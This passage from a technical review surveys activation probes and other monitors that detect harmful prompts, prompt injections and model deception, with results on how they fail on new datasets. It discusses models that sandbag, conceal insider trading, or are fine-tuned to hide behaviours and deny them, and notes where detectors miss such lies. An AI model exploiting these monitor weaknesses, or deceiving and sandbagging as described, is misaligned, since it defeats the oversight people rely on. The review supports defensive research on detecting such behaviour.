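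A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets, although each set of scores came from a different probe. The pooled AUROC can therefore fall below 1 even when every probe ranks its own dataset perfectly. For example, if one probe gives malicious prompts 0.3 and harmless ones 0.1, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.6, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 with equal numbers of prompts, because the first probe's malicious prompts score below the second's harmless ones.

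*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reported AUROC both averaged within datasets and pooled across them, using 29 datasets, seven of which contained both classes. A small neural network applied to every token had a mean AUROC of 0.844 within those seven datasets and a pooled AUROC of 0.747. Across five probe designs, the mean within datasets ranged from 0.814 to 0.918, compared with 0.998 for a linear probe in cross-validation. Differences in scale between datasets therefore explain only part of the loss. Performance depended more on the dataset than on the probe design. All five designs flagged more than 97% of the harmless tool-using conversations in the APIGen-MT dataset.

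### Searching for shortcuts

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The harmfulness probe could therefore rely on cues about the dataset instead of harmfulness, but this result doesn't show that it does.

Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email attacks, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. These directions accounted for 9.2% of the squared length of the harmfulness probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions.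 Information about dataset and harmfulness therefore overlaps in these activations, so removing dataset information also removes some information about harmfulness.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin measured how much of a feature's weight survives when any one dataset is missing. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

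rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A feature with a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without one dataset and 0.06 without another has a retention of 0.03 (0.06 divided by 2.0). Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which included 14 of the 50 sparse autoencoder features with the largest weights on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The share on Llama was 14% with a cutoff of 0.3, 28% with 0.5 and 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so comparing the two rates would not have exposed them.

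A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. For example, a feature that correctly detects instructions hidden in tool output could lose most of its weight when the only dataset with such attacks is left out. When Fomin deleted all 14 features on Llama, the mean AUROC within mixed datasets changed by only 0.001, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the loss on new datasets. A new dataset can differ in topic, format, length, vocabulary and labelling rules at once, and leaving it out measures only the combined effect of these differences.

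Single-class datasets explain only part of the loss. When five datasets containing both classes were each left out of training in turn, performance was still a weighted 12.5 percentage points below cross-validation. That calculation excluded BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables that is 95% malicious.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies but did not search exhaustively for the best settings. Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma helped most, raising accuracy by 0.7 points. Domain-adversarial training, which penalises a representation if a second classifier can identify the dataset from it, raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average, but results varied widely between datasets. Giving more weight to prompts from small datasets or balancing the categories of attack lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, and balancing the classes made almost no difference.

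Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than raw activations, but they did not reliably generalise better. On Llama, the pooled AUROC was 0.838 with these features and 0.912 with raw activations. On Gemma, the features did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3% for raw activations.

### Comparison with detectors that read text

A text classifier wouldn't necessarily do better than the Llama probe, despite the probe's drop from 0.996 to 0.912. Fomin compared the probe with Meta's classifiers PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to judge each input. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate on harmless datasets matched the other detector's. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector caught. The two Meta classifiers can't process the tool descriptions in InjecAgent.

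| Attack | PromptGuard 2 | Probe, 0.4% false positives | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, 3.0% | Llama as judge | Probe, 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Injections in emails and documents | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Injections in tool output | – | 24.3 | – | 87.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
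| Password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 63.4 |

At the two higher false positive rates, the probe did better than PromptGuard 2 on everything except direct harmful requests. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, PromptGuard 2 did better on three of the four kinds of attack that both could process. The probe had the advantage of training on the other datasets in the collection, which often contained related attacks.

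The judge's performance depended heavily on its prompt. Across four versions of the prompt, it caught between 11% and 93% of injections, with false positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. At a 3.5% false positive rate, the judge caught 46.0% of injections when its prompt included three worked examples, and the probe caught 68.2%. Of two classifiers trained specifically to detect prompt injections, ProtectAI's missed 92% of indirect injections and Deepset's flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

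### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Appending a short instruction to the prompt and reading the probe at the end of that instruction helps on left-out datasets. David and colleagues found that a neutral instruction raised a linear probe's accuracy on these datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%. The operator adds the instruction to a temporary copy of the model's stored calculations and then discards the copy, so the model's reply to the user doesn't change.

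David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such an instruction matters. They compared a series of additions, ranging from an unrelated fact about the ocean to a request to label the input malicious or benign. Because some datasets contain only one class, they ranked the malicious prompts in each left-out dataset against a shared pool of harmless prompts. The table shows the average change in AUROC across nine datasets, in hundredths, compared with no addition.

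| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a yes-or-no kind of decision | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify its grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify its length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify it as A or B, with no definitions | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
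| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones, with a difference of within 2 points according to a statistical test. David and Fomin conclude that the act of classifying affects the ranking more than the criterion does. The criterion still matters, though, since asking about length lowered the AUROC on Llama. It also mattered when the threshold was strict enough to give a 1% false positive rate. The malicious-or-benign instruction then raised the share of attacks caught on Llama by 19.6 percentage points, while the A-or-B instruction lowered it by 8.4.

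The largest gains came on datasets where the original probe was weakest. On Llama, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.911 for HarmBench and from 0.983 to 0.996 for AdvBench. This is partly because an AUROC near 1 has little room to rise. Qwen3.5-9B, whose probes already did well, gained little from any addition.

The wording mattered less for probes that pool over all tokens. Averaged over four pooling designs at Llama's last layer, the unrelated fact raised AUROC by 1.5 points, and the malicious-or-benign instruction raised it by 1.85.

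Gemma's activations may partly explain this. For each source of attacks, David and Fomin calculated the direction from the average harmless activation to the average malicious one. Without added text, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A classification instruction raised the similarity to 0.90, so a direction learned from some sources was more useful on another. But any added text, even the unrelated fact, produced most of the improvement in transfer between sources, so this explanation doesn't account for the extra benefit of classification. Better transfer also doesn't prove that a probe detects harm itself, since Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that similar probes can rely on trigger words and the form of instructions.

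### Training sets in which the source does not reveal the label

Some papers report better results on data from new sources. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used about 8,000 synthetic prompts, which GPT-4o wrote in high-stakes and low-stakes pairs matched for topic area, tone, language and approximate length. They also removed prompts with the most obvious giveaway words, but a classifier that only counted words could still label 88.9% of the training prompts correctly.

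McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical records, social media posts and conversations with tools. An attention probe, the best design on their development data, had a mean AUROC of 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic prompts. Fomin found almost the same loss on Llama and called it severe because detection had been near-perfect in cross-validation. McKenzie and colleagues called their result robust generalisation because the probe matched medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the compute. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%.

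Several choices made the high-stakes test easier than unknown traffic would be. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, which reduced the risk that the same prompt would be labelled differently in each. This helps keep the joint error J small in the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues. McKenzie and colleagues also discarded prompts to which GPT-4o gave a middling score, and they chose the probe design using separate samples from four of the six test datasets. On one of the other two, the attention probe beat every language-model monitor except Llama-3.3-70B. On the second, a set of social media posts about mental health, it lost to all the monitors, including Llama-3.3-70B, and wrongly flagged short remarks such as "What's the schedule?"

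Further training on 32 labelled examples from the new source improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. In a 2026 student project, Wiryadi tested similar probes on Indonesian translations of the outside datasets. The training data contained no Indonesian, but the mean AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B.

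The strongest results come from a study of AI agents. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injected instruction. They created 92 settings in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for agents, by combining different tasks, system prompts and attack templates, and trained the probes on eight of them. The strictest test used 16 other settings in which the task suite, system prompt and attack template were all new. In that test, the AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters.

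In these data, the setting does not reveal the label, because the same environment and system prompt produce both positive and negative examples, depending on whether the agent opens the file or message that contains the injection. More data therefore gave the probe more cases from which to learn to distinguish an injection from its surroundings. On Qwen3-8B, the AUROC in the strictest test was 0.909 with 256 training examples and 0.976 with about 32,000, and the gap between training and test results narrowed. Fomin's probes also had plenty of examples, but adding prompts from an all-malicious dataset does not break the link between source and label. As in the earlier example with harm and style, a probe needs examples whose label differs from the one their source would predict.

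The left-out settings were also more alike than separate public datasets. They shared AgentDojo's basic design, and two of the four new attack templates reused most of the wording of a training template. Dong and colleagues chose the best layer using the strictest test, which could have raised the result. But the probe also transferred beyond AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.965 on a mixture of InjecAgent and another benchmark, AgentDyn. A probe for Qwen3-8B trained in English reached 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo, and one trained in Chinese reached 0.953 in English, compared with about 0.975 for probes trained and tested in the same language.

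How well a probe works on left-out data also depends on the property it detects. Whether the latest tool output contains an instruction is a concrete fact about text the model has just read. When Dong and colleagues trained probes on the same model to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed, the AUROC on left-out settings fell to between 0.825 and 0.891. Harmfulness is a broader category, and its definition can vary between datasets.

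These tests mostly use text written without access to the probe. Dong and colleagues also had a language model rewrite injections until the agent followed them, and the existing probes still detected them with AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. The language model was trying only to control the agent and got no feedback from the probe, so this did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector.

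## Truth and deception probes tested on new tasks and new kinds of lie

Lies are harder to detect than injected instructions because a lie depends on what the model believes as well as on what it writes. Researchers at first hoped that one direction in the activations would separate true from false statements on every topic, so that a probe trained on simple facts could also assess a model's claims about anything, including its own conduct. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate linearly in several datasets, but Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had already failed on negated statements, which was evidence against a single direction.

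*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) points out that researchers had mostly tested truth probes on data similar to the training set, where probes can do well by relying on shortcuts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives some evidence for a truth direction shared across tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

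Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, but not on sycophantic lies, where the AUROC was about 0.55. To collect such lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched from its own answer to the user's.

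A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and narrow truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. When they removed the most general directions from the activations, they could still find others that separated true from false in one domain but barely did so in the rest. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that a general direction is missing. But a probe that works on all its training domains may still fail on a new one. For example, if one coordinate marked truth only for facts and another only for sycophantic answers, a probe with weights (1, 1) on them would work for both but give no information about a third kind of lie.

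The angle between two probes can explain why one fails on the other's data, if the calculation accounts for how the activations vary. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, Ying and colleagues calculate

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variance in AUROC between pairs of datasets. The ordinary cosine, which also counts weights on directions that hardly vary, explained 56%. However, calculating the correlation requires w_B, a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, so an operator who has no such examples can't use it as a warning.

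Transfer also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B before the models were trained as chat assistants. After that training, the AUROC fell to 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B model.

### From simple instructions to concealed insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect deception itself rather than the truth of a statement. They trained linear probes on two simple datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to short roleplaying scenarios. They then tested the probes on cases where Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging).

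The contrasting-instruction dataset pairs each statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who build on this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that training leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the sentence true or false. Because the two copies differ only in the instruction, the probe has to use the instruction's effect on the activations. At test time, the monitor averages the probe's scores over the tokens of a response.

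The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test datasets. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms on unrelated chat, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called such probes promising but did not think they performed well enough to be a robust defence.

The reported detection rate at that threshold was probably too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the monitor applies it to averages over whole responses. When they set the threshold from response averages, detection of deceptive roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC.

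### Training on one kind of deception and testing on another

A replication in August 2026 used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained a separate probe on each of three datasets from this work (roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. The mean AUROC was about 0.9 on unseen examples from the same dataset and 0.468 across datasets. In all five models, probes trained on roleplaying usually scored honest responses in the sandbagging dataset as more deceptive than sandbagged ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Without those five results, the cross-dataset mean would be about 0.52, which is still close to chance.

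The replication doesn't refute the results on the 70B model. The small models were given responses that the 70B model wrote, so their activations may reflect reading a lie rather than telling one. Format could also explain some of the failures, since the roleplaying data are free conversation and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. The choice of layer may matter too. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.606 from roleplaying to sandbagging on Llama-3.1-8B, where the replication found 0.157. The paper used a layer about halfway through the model and the replication used one about a quarter of the way through, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

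Reversed rankings are common in wider tests. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in 2026, ran five linear probes on a large collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked lies significantly below honest answers on at least one other. Flipping the sign of the score would correct the ranking, but an operator needs labelled examples from the new source to know when to flip it.

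Another suspected cause is training on text that the monitored model did not write, which researchers call off-policy data. Kirch and colleagues studied its effect on probes for eight behaviours. Deception probes lost the most AUROC when the subject matter changed. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues tested several detectors on lies that models told under instruction or after fine-tuning. Many results were near chance, both for the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and for a classifier based on follow-up questions.

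### Lies from a prompt and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these two sources of lies. For prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each one again with an instruction or situation that encouraged honesty or lying. About 5,000 examples used 64 prompts of each kind. The 31 models ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the experiment compared four detectors:

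- The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, retrained for each model.
- A new "Did-You-Lie" probe. The operator asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer.
- A classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions.
- A language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning.

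Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general index of capability. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ranged from 0.64 on Qwen3-4B to 0.95 on several larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, this probe scored 0.84 and the language-model judge scored 0.53.

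To study lies that come from training, Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms, models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. They gave Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected its responses to about 2,000 questions, lightly edited them, and fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. One organism assumes that every user is a woman and denies doing so when asked. Another deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English. Each mentions its hidden behaviour in its reasoning but not in its answers.

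The table gives the median results on prompted lies for the original Qwen models and on lies that the organisms learned in training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

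The judge that reads the reasoning did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had discarded training examples in which the reasoning didn't show the hidden belief.

The first probe's threshold was also poorly suited to trained lies, on which its AUROC was 0.75 but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary responses. Some of the apparent collapse is therefore a shift in scores, which an operator with labelled examples of the new kind of lie could partly correct by setting a new threshold.

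When a model has been trained to lie, a probe has to work on a changed model as well as new inputs, and fine-tuning alone can make a frozen probe fail, as in Duan's tests. Cooney and colleagues avoided that problem by training new detectors on each model organism's own activations, but they had to use prompted lies as training examples. They then tested the detectors on lies that differed in kind and came from the model's weights instead of an instruction in the text.

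To separate these changes, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to give the original Qwen 3.5 27B the same secret about the user's gender. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so the new kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its failure on the organisms seems to come from the fine-tuning. All the organisms come from two closely related models and one training method, so lies that arise differently, such as through reinforcement learning, could be easier or harder to detect.

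### The same gap without probes

Detectors that don't use probes can also generalize poorly to new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a conversation contained a lie. They collected lies in 12 settings, including denials of ability, false explanations of an answer and agreement with a mistaken user, then trained on half the types of lie and tested on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training set but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than simply asking the model.

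The lies came from the models themselves, so off-policy data can't fully explain the poor transfer. Combining more datasets didn't help either. Training on claims of being unable to handle ASCII art helped detect deliberate mistakes in chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Yet the much larger Qwen3-235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning, which means that much of the evidence must have been in the text.

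### A better direction in the same activations

Probes may transfer poorly because, even when the activations contain a direction that works on both datasets, training can produce a probe that uses a different one. The most direct evidence is the principal-component experiment described earlier, from *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Probes trained on roleplaying data from Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Restricting them to the few directions found by the label-guided search raised the AUROCs to 0.929 and 0.832.

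Simpler ways of choosing directions did worse. Directions with the most variance transferred poorly to these two datasets, and those with the largest weights in the original probe did no better than the full set. Even the directions that best separated honest from deceptive sandbagging responses gave a below-chance AUROC when their weights were learned from roleplaying data, presumably because some of them relate to deception differently in roleplaying and sandbagging.

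The researchers then tried to choose directions without using labels from the new data. For each of 100 directions, a language model read the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated directions had an AUROC of 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, recovering 78% of the improvement from the label-guided search. On sandbagging, they reached only 0.662, recovering 25%. The experiment covers one model and one training dataset, so it shows that a better choice sometimes exists, but not that a developer can reliably find it in advance.

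### One kind of deception or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe is enough to detect deception, because deception takes forms such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, factual statements, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the factual statements for 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

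They then compared the original honest-or-deceptive instructions with others written for particular kinds of deception, using ten test datasets. The original probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came from using instructions about dishonesty under pressure on a set of factual questions where the model has a reason to lie, for instance because it plays a company spokesperson. In one example from this set, the original probe flagged an honest answer about Boeing, but a probe for overt lies did not. The original probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging, although the same method had done very well on the 70B model.

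The 0.797 figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset using its test results. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% for a random choice, so the differences between probes aren't just luck. On synthetic data for 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Many of the probes also gave similar scores, which suggests that they detect fewer than 16 distinct signals.

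Specialised probes close less than half of the performance gap with probes trained and tested on the same dataset, which had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, compared with 0.797 for matched probes. An operator who doesn't know which kind of deception to expect could run all 16 probes and raise an alarm when any fires. But if each has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate can be as high as 16%, and keeping it at 1% would require stricter thresholds that miss more lies.

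### Comparing activations with fixed examples

Changing how a probe represents its input helps with a related task, predicting whether an answer is correct. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* replaces each activation with its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. If g(x) joins the activations from every layer into one long vector, and aᵢ is an anchor, the probe's input number i is

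rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

With 300 anchors, the probe has 300 inputs, each between 0 and π. Like normalisation, this removes the effect of an activation's length.

Anchored probes reached an AUROC of 0.753 on the transfer between mathematics datasets where standard probes had 0.63. They also did better in every transfer between trivia datasets, by up to 0.131. But they did no better between two datasets of unsafe conversations, averaging 0.779 compared with 0.783 for standard probes.

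The anchors may not account for all of the improvement, because the anchored probes read every layer and the standard probes read only one. The anchored probes already led by 0.039 on mathematics problems from the training dataset, and their lead was 0.123 on the new dataset. Anchored probes can also do little better than chance on a model they weren't trained on. Those trained on other models predicted the correctness of GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics with an AUROC of about 0.52, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.785. The experiments didn't include lies, and a wrong answer may be an honest mistake, so it is unknown whether anchors would help a deception probe.

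### Labels when nobody can check a belief

Some examples labelled as lies may not be lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, identify three ways this can happen. A model may give a false answer by reflex, as when fine-tuning teaches it to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It may play a character without trying to mislead anyone. Or the prompt may change what the model believes, so that its answer is sincere even though it contradicts what the model said elsewhere.

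Labelling problems affect the datasets in use. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure, then used GPT-5 to review the evidence. The review changed about 25% of the labels. Cooney and colleagues checked the part of *Liars' Bench* in which models give wrong answers to dangerous science questions. Their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels.

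The effect of such errors on AUROC is easy to calculate if they are random. Suppose a share p of the examples labelled as lies are honest and a share q of those labelled honest are lies. A detector that separates real lies perfectly, and scores examples of the same kind alike, then has a measured AUROC of

1 − (p + q)/2

With p = 0.34 and q = 0.13, this is 0.765. So if the reviewer was right and the errors were random, a perfect lie detector would get a mediocre score on those data.

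Random label errors can't explain most of the transfer failures, because they would lower results within a dataset too. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types of lie, and most of Natarajan and colleagues' single-dataset probes reached 0.993 or more. So the labels are predictable from the text or activations within each dataset, but they may mark different things in different datasets, such as roleplay in one and agreement with the user in another. If so, no single probe can match all the labels, even if it detects real lies perfectly. In an extreme case, Ying and colleagues' other difficult dataset counts true statements as lies when they follow an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.

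Test results also depend on the definition of a lie. *Liars' Bench* counts any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie. EleutherAI objects that this includes a response in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then places the city in Luxembourg. Such a response is unlikely to deceive anyone. A probe for deceptive intent could reasonably give it a low score, and the test would count that as a mistake.

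A high detection rate can also be misleading. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, tested sandbagging detectors that read text rather than activations. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, so they caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model.

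EleutherAI showed that a detector can succeed even when the response contains no evidence of lying. The researchers paired the same reply, which claimed not to know the answer, with 60 trivia questions that a model reliably got right and 60 that it reliably got wrong. Three language-model judges distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The judges seem to have relied on whether they could answer the question themselves, which is a good guide to whether another model can answer it but not to whether that model has a secret goal.

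Cooney and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of what their organisms believed by testing them on tasks that involve the secret indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organism based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender it had learned in 78% of cases. This is better evidence than a denial alone, but the approach is partly circular. Confirming a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the tests can include only lies that some method has already exposed. Results on those lies may overstate how well a detector would work on lies that leave no trace in the reasoning or in other tasks.

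Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and observing whether the behaviour changes. If a model misleads strategically rather than by trained reflex, its behaviour should depend on what its audience already knows. Even without such evidence, researchers can compare detectors on the same labels, or test whether a detector catches a harmful behaviour regardless of what the model believes about it. Cooney and colleagues consider that second use plausible for current detectors, but they don't think these detectors can support a claim such as 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal.

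## Experiments that change one property of the input

Tests on new datasets change many properties of the input at once, whereas a controlled experiment starts from one set of prompts and changes a single property. For example, translating a request changes its wording but not its meaning, so a probe for harm should give about the same score. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" changes the meaning but keeps almost all of the wording, so the score should fall.

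A failure can still have two explanations. The probe may have learned from too few kinds of text, or the model's activations for the altered text may no longer separate the two classes. Retraining the probe on altered text tells these apart. If A(clean, altered) is the AUROC of a probe trained on clean text and tested on altered text, the total loss is

A(clean, clean) − A(clean, altered) = [A(clean, clean) − A(altered, altered)] + [A(altered, altered) − A(clean, altered)]

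The first bracket is the representation loss, which remains even after the probe is retrained on altered text. The second is the transfer loss, which comes from training on clean text. If the AUROC were 0.99 on clean text, 0.95 on altered text with retraining and 0.60 on altered text without it, the representation loss would be 0.04 and the transfer loss 0.35.

### Harmless requests worded like harmful ones

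Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last-token activations of seven models. Each training set combined one dataset of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts, and the probes correctly classified more than 98% of unseen prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then took probes trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval, and tested them on three other datasets. The table shows the percentage of each new dataset that the probes flagged as harmful, for three of the models.

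| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

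Each new dataset contains only one class, so these percentages depend on the probe's fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC for these tests, but the percentages limit what it could be. Suppose a probe flags a share t of the harmful prompts and a share f of the harmless ones. A harmful prompt must outscore a harmless one if the probe flags only the harmful prompt, and must score lower if the probe flags only the harmless one. Therefore

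t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For the Llama probe trained on BeaverTailsEval, the AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.90. The upper end is close to the 0.912 that Fomin measured for the same model on left-out datasets, so the two results may differ less than they appear to. But a new threshold can't fix every error. The Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a tenth of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so its AUROC is at most 0.90 and could be far lower. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

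One likely reason is that the two harmful training sets consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mainly of commands, so a probe could have learned to classify questions as harmful. Probes on the first and middle layers failed on AdvBench much as probes on the last layer did.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the original pairs of datasets was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Word and phrase counts are therefore enough to predict most labels in these datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes rely on them.

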